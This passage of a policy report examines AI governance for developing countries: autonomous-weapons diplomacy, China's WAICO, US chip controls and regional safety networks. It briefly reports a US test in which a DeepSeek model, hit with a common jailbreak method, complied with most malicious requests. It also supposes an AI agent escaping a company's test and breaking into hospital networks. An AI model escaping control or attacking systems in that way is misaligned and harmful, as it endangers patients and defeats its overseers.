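Part of the explanation is the consensus rule in Geneva. Human Rights Watch (2024) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as military powers that have exploited it. Because one objection can block a decision, a bloc of 33 Latin American and Caribbean countries has no more power than a single country. Russia also exploited procedure in 2023, when a dispute over the rules took up more than a day of the members' meeting, according to *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (Stop Killer Robots, 2023).

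But consensus can't be the whole explanation, because governments can negotiate elsewhere. Working outside the Geneva treaty, they agreed to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. In 2017 a conference set up by the General Assembly adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, with 122 countries in favour and every nuclear-armed state absent. The countries that want rules on autonomous weapons could do the same.

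They have hesitated because a treaty without the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Türkiye would leave out several of the main developers and exporters of armed drones. Its members would give up weapons that most of them don't have, while their enemies could go on buying them. Supporters reply that a treaty can make a weapon disreputable even among countries that never join, as the landmine ban did to some extent. Holdouts can also join later, as Argentina and Brazil did with the Treaty of Tlatelolco.

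Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the landmine ban because they feared a Russian attack. All of them except Finland had abstained on autonomous weapons in 2024. Even a binding treaty with a good record may not hold when its members think they need the weapon to survive, so it would be hard to persuade Russia's neighbours to accept an autonomous weapons ban that did not include Russia.

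Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy," but for now the developing countries that want a treaty have mostly accepted weaker texts to keep the great powers in the negotiations. This is reasonable if the talks to 2028 produce rules that military powers will follow. If they don't, the countries will have spent two more years negotiating while the weapons spread.

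### Votes and conduct

A government's vote on a weapon can have very little to do with what its armed forces buy. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and vehicles within two years. The United States voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons that November. By October 2026, when it set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, it was voting against such texts. American weapons development continued throughout, despite the sharp reversal in the country's votes.

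China's record is also hard to interpret. It has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that few planned weapons would qualify. For example, a weapon would qualify only if it could not be switched off once launched. China can therefore vote for resolutions that express concern about autonomous weapons without giving up any of its own.

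The same caution applies to developing countries. Nigeria is among the countries ready to negotiate, and its air force flies armed drones from China. People control these drones remotely, so using them doesn't contradict Nigeria's position. But on a newer model, a software setting may determine whether the weapon waits for a person's approval, and no resolution gives anyone the right to inspect that setting. Egypt told the First Committee in 2023 that algorithms must never be in full control of decisions to kill, as Computer Weekly reported, but outsiders would have no way to check whether any army, including Egypt's, kept to that in a war.

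On civilian AI, a government can vote for the Scientific Panel without testing the chatbots in its own hospitals, and laboratories in a country that votes against the panel may still share results. Governments also separate their votes from their business dealings. Zambia, for example, could abstain on Russia's draft and the next month accept computing power from a Chinese company, training from an American one, or both.

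## Competing offers from China and the United States

China and the United States both want developing countries as customers and supporters, so a government such as Zambia's can often get something from each. China offers a new international organisation, training, and models that anyone can download. The American offer is mostly commercial. US companies sell chips, cloud services and models, and the US government helps them sell but also decides who may buy.

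The competition can help poor countries by giving each side a reason to improve its terms. But it hinders cooperation on safety if a country's choice of supplier determines which tests it can run and whom it can run them with.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian signatories. The Asian signatories included Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia. China had invited 24 states to be founders, according to 72news.ru. The AI conference that opened the day after the signing drew representatives of 102 countries and international organisations, most of which had not signed, according to Shanghai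 Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. Months before it signed, Vietnam had passed an AI law that borrows many terms from the EU's, so countries evidently don't have to adopt Chinese-style rules before they join.

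According to the summary of the agreement in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, WAICO is independent and follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote international cooperation and keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The summary doesn't mention a governing body, a voting rule or a budget.

We could learn more about WAICO from those details than from its aims. The ozone fund's voting rule, for example, gives developing countries power over the donors' money. If WAICO's members each have one vote and pay by an agreed formula, it could work much like OPANAL. But if China pays for the building and staff and picks the head, the other 37 members will have little control over WAICO.

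Safety is one of WAICO's aims, but testing is not among its announced tasks. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a body of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems interoperable and supporting open-source software. The technical standards could include safety tests, but they could also be limited to matters such as how two systems exchange data. On 9 November Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said that WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building for the global South (Yicai, 2026).

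China was the first country to ratify the agreement. Its legislature voted on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and Beijing Daily (2026) published the one-sentence decision. Russia's prime minister signed a decree accepting the agreement on 18 November, according to Vesti (2026). Both countries' paperwork goes to Beijing because China is the depositary, the government that keeps the treaty and receives ratifications.

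WAICO's legal start date is less clear. Klerk (2026), a Russian business site, says the agreement takes effect on 26 November but gives the same date for the Russian decree, so the date may apply only to Russia. Three days after China ratified, Guo was still talking about preparations to set up the organisation. WAICO therefore has a broad written mandate but no record yet on funding, staffing or surviving a shock.

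### Chinese training and open models

China has promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars over five years, according to *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (2026), a commentary on the state-run site China.org.cn. If the 134 members of the G77 shared the places equally, each would get seven or eight a year. Seven people a year could soon staff a small testing laboratory, but only if they learned to test models, and some of the places may be in seminars that last a few days.

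China is also building centres for AI applications with members of ASEAN, the African Union, the Arab League and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China had been "making inroads" in Southeast Asia through such capacity building, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

The open-weight models are probably more useful to safety testers than the seminars. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds, and a developer that publishes them lets anyone run the model on their own machines. A laboratory in Nairobi can then repeat a test on the same file a year later. If a model runs only on a company's servers, the company can change it overnight or close the laboratory's account.

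Running a large open model is still expensive. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, the model needs 1,400 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so it takes ten of them just to load the model. At roughly $30,000 each, the chips cost $300,000, before servers, electricity and engineers. Smaller models can run on one chip, but they are less capable.

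The chips in this example are American. Huawei sells a Chinese alternative, the Ascend. But in 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US export official, estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year and would deliver most or all of them inside China. So a developing country that wants to run the largest Chinese models may well need American hardware.

China doesn't publish conditions for its offers, but it seeks diplomatic support. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which China (2025) resubmitted to a UN commission, asks countries to give development and security equal weight and to settle differences through dialogue. The initiative also opposes technological monopolies and exclusive groups, which is how Beijing describes American chip controls and the alliances behind them. Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025)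 calls AI "an international public good". Governments that endorse this language strengthen China's case against the chip controls, whether or not they care about the controls themselves.

### American exports and chip controls

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to promote exports of the "American AI technology stack". Groups of US companies put together packages of chips, data centre equipment, data systems, models, security measures and applications, and propose countries to sell them to. The US government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. One stated aim of the order is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, US officials added a "Tech Corps", a Peace Corps scheme to send volunteers to help partner countries use American AI.

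A hospital system in Kenya might well prefer such a package to a free Chinese model because the package would come with engineers to call when something broke. But its security measures mainly protect the system from intruders and wouldn't necessarily reveal whether a chatbot mistranslates a prescription into Swahili.

The United States also restricts who can buy advanced AI chips. In October 2022 it barred sales of the most advanced ones to China. A year later it began requiring licences for sales to more than forty other countries, partly to stop chips from reaching China through them. The requirement covered Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but not Brazil, Indonesia or Kenya. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped sales to most of the world. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies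 had to comply, and preferred to bargain with countries one at a time.

US policy on chip sales to China has changed direction more than once. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review such sales case by case. The policy still barred sales of Nvidia's newer chips. By July 2026 *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* was criticising new efforts to tighten the controls. A data centre takes years to plan and build, so a buyer in Central Asia has to commit money without knowing what Washington will allow years later.

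A column in the Kenyan newspaper The Star argues that the controls and Washington's "selective partnerships" divide the world's AI systems and limit equal access to innovation. For Kenya, price looks like a bigger obstacle than licensing. The column says little about the controls' purpose, which is to keep a rival's armed forces from getting better AI. Someone worried about model risk could support the controls for a similar reason, since they limit the number of places where anyone can train a frontier model.

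Washington's opposition to a strong UN role in AI fits its commercial offer. At the Geneva Dialogue in July 2026, American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to TNW. In August 2025, Trump threatened to impose extra tariffs on, and restrict chip exports to, countries whose digital taxes or regulations discriminated against American technology companies. A government that wants American chips therefore has a reason to regulate American models lightly.

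### Dependence on one supplier

Suppose a health ministry builds a small data centre with Nvidia chips. Its engineers adapt their software to those chips and train their colleagues on them. Three years later, Huawei offers a cheaper system. Switching would mean buying the machines, rewriting some of the software and retraining the staff, so the ministry stays with Nvidia. Each year of use makes switching more expensive and gives the US government, which licenses Nvidia's exports, more leverage over the ministry.

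The ministry could try to protect itself by buying some chips from each side. But in May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export rules. Less than a week later, a deputy minister in Malaysia announced a national AI system that would run on Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the statement the next day. Malaysia's data centre industry depends heavily on American chips, which may explain why her office withdrew it so quickly.

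Open models weaken this kind of dependence, because neither the developer nor its government can take back a downloaded file. The country still needs the developer for improvements. If Moonshot stopped publishing its weights, its users could keep the old model, but that model would fall further behind newer ones every few months.

### Conditions on access

The United Arab Emirates shows what a buyer of American technology may have to give up. In April 2024, Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in the Emirati AI company G42, which had already promised to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. In July 2026, the United States relaxed its chip curbs for the UAE following Emirati support in the conflict with Iran, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The order of events doesn't prove that the support led to the change, but other governments would hardly be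 surprised if access to chips depended on taking a side.

Some licence conditions can make AI safer. Requiring guards, locked server rooms and checks on customers makes it harder for criminals to steal a model or rent computing power anonymously. The US government could also require buyers to report large training runs, much as Abungu and colleagues want host countries to do. But conditions meant to exclude a rival can also prevent cooperation on safety. For example, if a licence bars Chinese engineers from a data centre in Kazakhstan, a Kazakh laboratory can't run a joint safety test there with a Chinese laboratory.

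### Incompatible testing rules

Before a chatbot is released to the public, Chinese regulators check it for content that the state forbids, including content that could undermine the state's authority. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed American safety institute, tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and counted agreement with the Chinese government's narratives as a fault. A candid answer about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square would therefore fail the Chinese check, while repeating the Chinese government's account would count against a model in CAISI's test. A country that wants both powers to approve its systems would need two versions of them.

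CAISI also tested ordinary security. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI exports, so an Indonesian buyer has some reason to want an independent check. An Indonesian university could repeat the test fairly easily because DeepSeek publishes its weights.

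The two governments clash mostly over political speech. Neither wants a chatbot to explain how to make nerve gas or recommend the wrong dose of a drug. Developing countries could agree on tests for those subjects and leave out the political questions. WAICO's work on standards could help if its members adopted tests that others already use. If it produced a separate set, a small regulator would have to choose between the two sets or pay for both.

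### Pressure over membership

In July 2025 Trump threatened an extra 10 percent tariff on countries that sided with what he called the anti-American policies of BRICS. Brazil and Indonesia, both BRICS members, signed the WAICO agreement a year later.

Two large countries joined despite the threat, but this is weak evidence of how smaller ones responded to it. Indonesia has 280 million people and minerals that American companies want. A government with less to offer might have stayed away from Shanghai to avoid trouble, and would have had no reason to announce it. Russia, Cuba and Iran risked little by signing because they were already under heavy American sanctions.

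China can also apply pressure, though any refusal to join WAICO is so recent that a penalty would be hard to detect. A country that borrows from Chinese banks or sells most of its copper to China may sign without being threatened. The Chinese summary of the agreement contains no bar on joining other bodies, so the offer is easier to accept and a country such as Tanzania does not have to choose.

### How Kazakhstan, Indonesia and the UAE hedge

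Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership in setting up WAICO and said the organization could become a leading institution in global AI, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also discussed AI and farming with executives of Chinese technology companies in Shanghai on the day of the signing, according to Qazinform's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

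Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement, but the national supercomputer it launched in July 2025 runs on American chips from Nvidia. That November, while President Tokayev was in Washington, the two sides announced a deal for about $2 billion more of them. Zhaslan Madiyev, who signed the WAICO agreement for Kazakhstan, heads the ministry responsible for both the supercomputer and the chip deal. Staying out of WAICO might have annoyed China and Russia, which both border Kazakhstan. Joining had few drawbacks, though Kazakhstan still needed American approval for its chips.

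Airlangga Hartarto, the minister who had led Indonesia's tariff talks with the United States, signed for Indonesia. In a joint statement that the White House published in July 2025, Indonesia agreed to remove restrictions on exports of critical minerals to the United States and to cooperate on export controls. These promises needn't conflict with WAICO membership, but they could if a WAICO project needed Indonesia to share American equipment with a Chinese company. Washington's leverage comes mainly from trade, because Indonesia was not on the 2023 list of countries that need licences for advanced chips.

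The UAE has moved closest to the United States on hardware. In May 2025 the two countries agreed to build a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would run on American chips and have American companies as major users. Four months later, a state-backed university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on an open model from China's Alibaba. The university developed it with G42, the company that had removed Chinese hardware to satisfy the US government.

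| Country | Ties with China | Ties with the United States | Main American leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | WAICO founder; talks with Chinese technology companies | Nvidia supercomputer; $2 billion chip deal | Chip licences |
| Indonesia | WAICO founder; Chinese cloud services | Trade and minerals commitments; Microsoft cloud services | Access to the US market |
| United Arab Emirates | K2 Think, built on a Chinese model | AI campus; Microsoft's stake in G42 | Chip licences |

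All three hedge on decisions that commit them to very little and that they can reverse the next year, such as signing an agreement or downloading a model. Kazakhstan and the UAE rely mostly on one side for chips, which cost billions and tie up engineers for years. Malawi would find even this much hedging difficult, since it has neither the UAE's money nor Indonesia's minerals to bargain with.

These arrangements were mainly about chips, investment and trade. A government could add safety terms by asking each supplier for access to its models before release, or for permission to publish test results. The best time to ask is before signing the chip deal, because the supplier has less reason to agree afterwards.

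### A forum for excluded countries or an instrument of Chinese influence

Xi Jinping presents WAICO as an answer to the call of the global South. According to KBC, António Guterres supported it at the Shanghai conference, saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table" and that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. This argument is strongest for countries in neither the G7 nor the OECD, because they are founders of WAICO but had no part in writing most of the earlier AI agreements.

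Founding members don't necessarily have much say, however. *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* claims that WAICO gives underrepresented countries a real role in drafting. But China had proposed the organisation, chosen the first invitees and offered the site before most members had formally committed. The governments that signed in late July joined under a finished text, which is the kind of inclusion that Okolo and Raji object to.

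The White House distrusted China's aims before WAICO existed. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 accuses Chinese companies of using international bodies to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and tells American officials to counter Chinese influence in those bodies. Some remarks by WAICO's supporters fit this suspicion. *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* says approvingly that China is "weaving a web of mutual dependence". Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, said he expected membership to help promote Russian technology in foreign markets, according to 72news.ru.

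Host countries often have interests of their own. The United States hosts the UN's headquarters and is the depositary of its Charter, and most governments still find the UN useful. The International Monetary Fund is a more worrying comparison. Its major decisions need 85 percent of the votes, and the United States holds about 16 percent, so it can block any of them alone. If WAICO gives China a similar veto, the charge of Chinese influence will be hard to rebut. If each member has one vote, the other members could outvote China, although those that depend on its loans may not want to.

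The evidence so far somewhat favours the view that WAICO is a vehicle for Chinese influence, because China made most of the choices that are publicly known. Membership could still be worthwhile for Togo, which may gain trained officials and cheaper software even if the organisation mainly serves Beijing. Those benefits wouldn't show that WAICO is useful for safety. A good test of that would be whether it ever publishes a report that finds a serious fault in a Chinese model.

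### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. Axios reported the plan in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and said the next exchange was due by November. The Americans call the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

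Officials from the two countries already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, but they issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was only a sentence or two long and did not provide for inspections, but if it holds, it also makes people in Kenya and Brazil safer. The new channel could also help protect them by making Washington and Beijing less likely to mistake an AI accident for an attack.

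A warning channel between the United States and China could also leave developing countries uninformed. If an AI agent escaped from a company's test and started breaking into hospital networks in several countries, US officials might warn their Chinese counterparts within the hour, while Nigerian officials learned about it from their own hospitals. The two governments could fix this with little effort by passing warnings on to the national teams that already handle cyberattacks in most countries, but they would have to arrange this in addition to the channel.

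Better relations between China and the United States would bring both benefits and risks for the hedging states. If the two powers agreed on how to test AI models for the most dangerous abilities, a laboratory in Kazakhstan could use the same tests on American and Chinese models. But the two powers would also have less reason to compete for Kazakhstan's favour. They might settle the rules between themselves and present them to everyone else, which would leave little bargaining power to countries that had relied on their rivalry.

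Latin American governments faced a similar situation in June 1963, when Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline. The hotline might help the two powers end the next crisis sooner, but it would not keep nuclear weapons out of Latin America, so the region needed its own treaty.

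## Partnerships among developing countries

Developing countries have also started joint AI projects of their own, but many aim to spread the technology rather than make it safer. The safety projects are new. Southeast Asian governments adopted a safety network in 2025, research groups from three continents launched another in 2026, and African researchers have proposed a continental institute.

### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

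Malaysia has led the ASEAN AI Safety Network, or ASEAN AI SAFE, from the start. ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the project in January 2025. MyDIGITAL, a Malaysian government agency, says in *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025) that Malaysia's digital ministry then ran a feasibility study and consulted the other members. ASEAN's leaders adopted the founding declaration at their summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, while Malaysia held the group's rotating chair. Digital Policy Alert's *Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network* lists ten countries that are to carry it out, including Singapore, Vietnam and Myanmar. Timor-Leste, which joined ASEAN at the same summit, isn't on the list.

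Participation in the ASEAN AI Safety Network is voluntary. Its tasks are to share knowledge, coordinate research and help members develop safeguards, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. These tasks are so broad that an annual conference could arguably fulfil them. The leaders founded the network before settling its funding or operating rules, which they left to their ministers, and asked Malaysia to draft a proposal.

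The opening of the ASEAN AI Safety Network has slipped. In August 2025, The Sun's *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit* (2025) put the first stage in early 2026. In January 2026 Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Secretariat for Asean AI Safety Network to be based in KL* (2026). But in July ASEAN's secretary-general still said the formal start would come "within this year" (Kao (2026), in *Remarks by H.E. Dr. Kao Kim Hourn, Secretary-General of ASEAN*). A delay of less than a year is normal for a new regional body, but neither Kao's speech nor MyDIGITAL's statement gave a budget, a number of staff or a date for a first joint test, which is more worrying.

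The host is also still building its own expertise. In July 2026 the Malaysian government announced a national AI safety institute, whose work will include red teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses (*Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO*). On 24 November Gobind told parliament that the government was developing the institute (Xinhua, *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official*, 2026). Singapore's institute has operated since 2024. It tests models for data leaks, fraud and harmful content (The Straits Times, *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*). For the next year or two, the network's technical work would probably depend heavily on Singapore.

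Singapore takes over the ASEAN chair in 2027. *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026) describes plans for shared AI tools for businesses and easier movement of data between countries, but safety is not the main theme. The Philippines, which held the chair in 2026, prepared a leaders' declaration on helping small businesses grow with AI. A permanent secretariat could keep the safety work going while the chair's priorities change each year. Gobind made a similar argument in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), he wanted institutions that outlast governments, the power to enforce standards, and experts who can anticipate the next generation of risks. The secretariat could be a lasting institution of this kind and perhaps provide the experts. National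 regulators would still have to enforce standards, because a voluntary network can't.

ASEAN can write binding rules when its members want them, but they have so far kept AI safety optional. By July 2026 they had finished negotiating a legally binding agreement on digital trade, which Kao expected them to sign in November. The agreement includes cooperation on AI, and MyDIGITAL describes the safety network as aligned with it. But the Egyptian news site El Balad reported that Malaysia's trade minister named easier cross-border payments and common customs declarations as the agreement's two main priorities.

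Malaysia also has offers from both China and the United States. In Manila on 16 November 2026, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that China had agreed to transfer AI technology and to train people from Malaysia and other ASEAN countries. Malaysia also called for ASEAN and China to cooperate on safeguards, according to the Malaysian newspaper The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026). Two days later Malaysia and the United States announced $50 million in American support for a Malaysian government cloud, as The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development* reported. Indonesia and Kazakhstan hedge in the same way. This hedging could bring the network trained people and computing power, but the secretariat would find it hard to publish a damning test of a Chinese or American model if the model's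 home country had trained most of the secretariat's staff.

### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

Five research and policy organisations, not governments, founded the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. They launched it at the New Delhi summit on 20 February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). Two of them, Digital Futures Lab and the responsible-AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, are Indian. The others are the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, ITS Rio in Brazil, and the International Innovation Corps, which began at the University of Chicago and works mainly in India.

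Urvashi Aneja, founder of Digital Futures Lab, argued at the launch that many developing countries are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. Aneja said independent groups could fill part of the gap because they work close to where people use AI and can see failures that laboratory tests miss.

Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a pregnant woman whose waters break and who may need urgent care. In some local languages, the phrase for this translates literally as "thrown away water", and a health chatbot that takes it literally could miss the emergency. To test for this, midwives would collect the phrases patients use, testers would give each one to the chatbot, and a clinician would check whether the reply told the woman to get help. The test needs little computing power, and most of the cost is paying for the time of people who know both the language and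 the medicine.

Aneja announced five projects:

- tests of how well models perform in several languages
- a classification of the harms that AI does to women, for use in recording incidents
- guidance for governments that buy AI
- better methods of evaluation, including ways to study effects on jobs
- tests of whether AI tools meet the needs of doctors and other health workers

The five projects are mostly about deployment risk, and none is about model risk. Aneja named partners for several but gave no budget or staff numbers. The network had no results at its launch and planned to start all five projects within a year, so some might not begin until early 2027.

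The network's relations with AI companies could matter more than its size. At the same summit, leading developers made voluntary promises to share data on how people use their models and to support testing in more languages. Abhishek Singh of India's government AI programme saw the network as a way to help carry out those promises. With usage data, testers could learn which questions people ask, in which languages, and so which failures are likely to hurt the most people.

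The network's founders are independent organisations, so a change of government in one country wouldn't close it. Each founder has its own staff, so ITS Rio could continue its work on evaluation if an Indian partner dropped out. Loss of funding is the more likely threat. Research groups usually depend on grants, as the Global Center on AI Governance did for its index of responsible AI, so donors in rich countries could end work led by people in developing countries.

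Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, one of the founders' representatives, worried at the launch that too many networks were starting at once, with others in Africa, in China and through the United Nations. He wanted them to coordinate and focus on problems that no country can solve alone. A small country may have only a handful of people who can evaluate a language model, and attending the meetings of four networks would leave them little time for testing.

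### African proposals for a safety institute

In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) set out a proposal for an African AI safety institute after finding little work on AI safety on the continent. They used an earlier edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, with data from late 2021 to late 2023. In 30 of the 41 African countries covered, researchers had found no evidence that governments or other organisations were working on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Only Kenya had evidence of all three things the researchers looked for: a government policy, government action and work by other organisations.

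The proposed institute would test models developed in Africa, study the risks AI poses there and advise governments. Segun and colleagues also want it to have enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. Separately, they propose tests in at least 25 African languages and a system to detect deepfakes and disinformation early, including in languages such as Swahili and Oromo that safety research has largely neglected.

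One proposal would add a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security, with an initial mandate of at least ten years. The forum would publish an annual report on incidents and gaps in the rules, draft model regulations, and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of African users. The ten-year mandate is a good idea because it would outlast most grants and several elections. Joint negotiation could also give small markets such as Malawi more leverage over companies.

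The funding plan is less reassuring. Segun and colleagues would seek money from companies and non-profit organisations. An institute that relied on Microsoft or Google would find it awkward to report that one of their models had failed. The African Union would struggle to replace that money, since outside partners pay for much of its programme spending. In 2016 its leaders agreed on a 0.2 percent levy on eligible imports so that the union could fund itself, but many members have not applied it.

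The African Union's 2024 Continental AI Strategy includes technical standards for safety and security among its fifteen areas of action. Under that heading, the union asks governments to develop rules for advanced AI and calls for an annual conference on AI safety in Africa and an expert group on AI, peace and security. By mid-2025 the union had appointed the experts, but Segun and colleagues were still asking for the conference. They welcome the strategy but note that it contains little on technical safety measures and depends on each government to carry it out. The declaration from the Global AI Summit on Africa, held in Kigali in April 2025, also contained little on safety.

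Africa has a political mandate for cooperation on AI safety, but the plan's supporters had not yet secured the money and staff to act on it. Kenya's membership in the International Network could help an African institute get started, because Kenyan officials already know the people who run the other institutes. That membership would be less useful if Kenya's partners came to assume that Kenya speaks for all 55 members of the African Union.

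### BRICS and Latin America

BRICS has the resources that the other groups lack. Its members include China, which builds frontier models, and India, which has a large public stock of AI chips. In Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, its leaders adopted a statement on the global governance of AI, calling for a central role for the UN, respect for each country's laws and sovereignty, and wider access to the technology. The statement set out principles but did not create a laboratory or a joint testing programme.

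The BRICS members would find it hard to go much further together, given the rivalry between China and India and the split between Brazil and Russia over autonomous weapons. They agree most easily that the United States and its allies should not write the rules alone, but that doesn't help them decide how to test a model. A joint evaluation of Chinese models by Indian and Brazilian engineers would be valuable, since few people would suspect both countries of the same bias. Many Chinese models are free to download, so India and Brazil could evaluate them without China's permission or the involvement of BRICS.

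Latin American governments issued joint declarations on ethical AI in Santiago in 2023 and Montevideo in 2024. UNESCO and CAF, the region's development bank, helped convene the governments. The declarations help countries agree on aims but do not provide for testing AI systems.

Over thirty Latin American institutions work together on LatAm-GPT, a language model that Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence coordinates. Each institution keeps ownership of the text it supplies, and a licence sets out how others may use it. The collection includes text in Spanish, Portuguese and Indigenous languages such as Quechua. By early 2026 it exceeded 8 terabytes, according to *South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

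LatAm-GPT is a project to build and use AI, but safety testers could borrow its licensing system. A test loses its value if developers train a model on the answers. A Peruvian university could write medical questions in Quechua and license them only for evaluation, so a developer who trained on them would break a contract. Testers could try this through Latin America's part of the Global South Network, where ITS Rio is already working on evaluation methods. Brazil may eventually have an official body for such work too. *Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, from the Centre for Communication Governance at an Indian law university, includes Brazil in a survey of countries with existing or planned safety institutes.

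### South–South projects that are about adoption

Governments and development agencies often describe regional AI projects as South–South cooperation. The projects below help people build or use AI. They are not safety work, but some could supply things that safety testers need.

| Project | Main purpose | Possible use in safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| LatAm-GPT | A language model for Latin America and the Caribbean | Licensed text and native speakers to write test questions |
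| South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing | Computing power for researchers in southern Africa | Machines on which to run open models |
| InkubaLM | A small model for African languages such as Swahili, Hausa and Zulu | A locally made model to test |
| AI Ready ASEAN | Lessons in AI for students, teachers and parents | Trained users who can recognise and report failures |

Programmes labelled South–South can also have funders from wealthier countries. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supports AI Ready ASEAN, so the programme is closer to triangular cooperation than to South–South. It has trained over 100,000 learners, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *ASEAN unveils digital outlook, AI readiness research* (2026). The programme's researchers found that almost 90 percent of the Vietnamese students in their study used generative AI, but only about a quarter had received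 formal training in it. This is a good reason to teach people about AI and also to test the tools they already use, but the programme was not set up to do that testing.

### The case for pooling

Sharma and Munga, like Okolo and Raji, argue that developing countries should pool money and expertise because few can afford to work alone. These countries' public institutions also face similar problems, so a policy that works in one is often easier for another to adapt than one from Europe or the United States. Pooling also gives them more bargaining power with technology companies and donors. Sharma and Munga focus mainly on building and using AI, but much of this also applies to safety.

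Language is the clearest case, since Kenya and Tanzania can share a test in Swahili, and Nigeria and Niger can share one in Hausa. In the earlier cost-sharing example, each country paid 1 to adapt a common test to its own language, and a group of four lost 0.5 each. If a common language cut that cost to 0.2, each would gain 0.3. A small group of neighbours could then continue without the donor that a larger and more varied group would need.

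A shared language doesn't guarantee that one country's test will suit another, however. Sharma and Munga recall that Brazil taught farming techniques from its Cerrado savannah to African countries, including Mozambique, Ghana and Senegal. Harvests improved in some places, but in others the methods contributed to worn-out soil and water shortages. Researchers and farmers in Mozambique and Zambia then changed the techniques to use less water. A Brazilian test of medical chatbots could have similar problems in Mozambique. Mozambicans would understand its Portuguese, but it might include questions about drugs their clinics don't stock and too few about malaria, so Mozambique would need people who could rewrite it.

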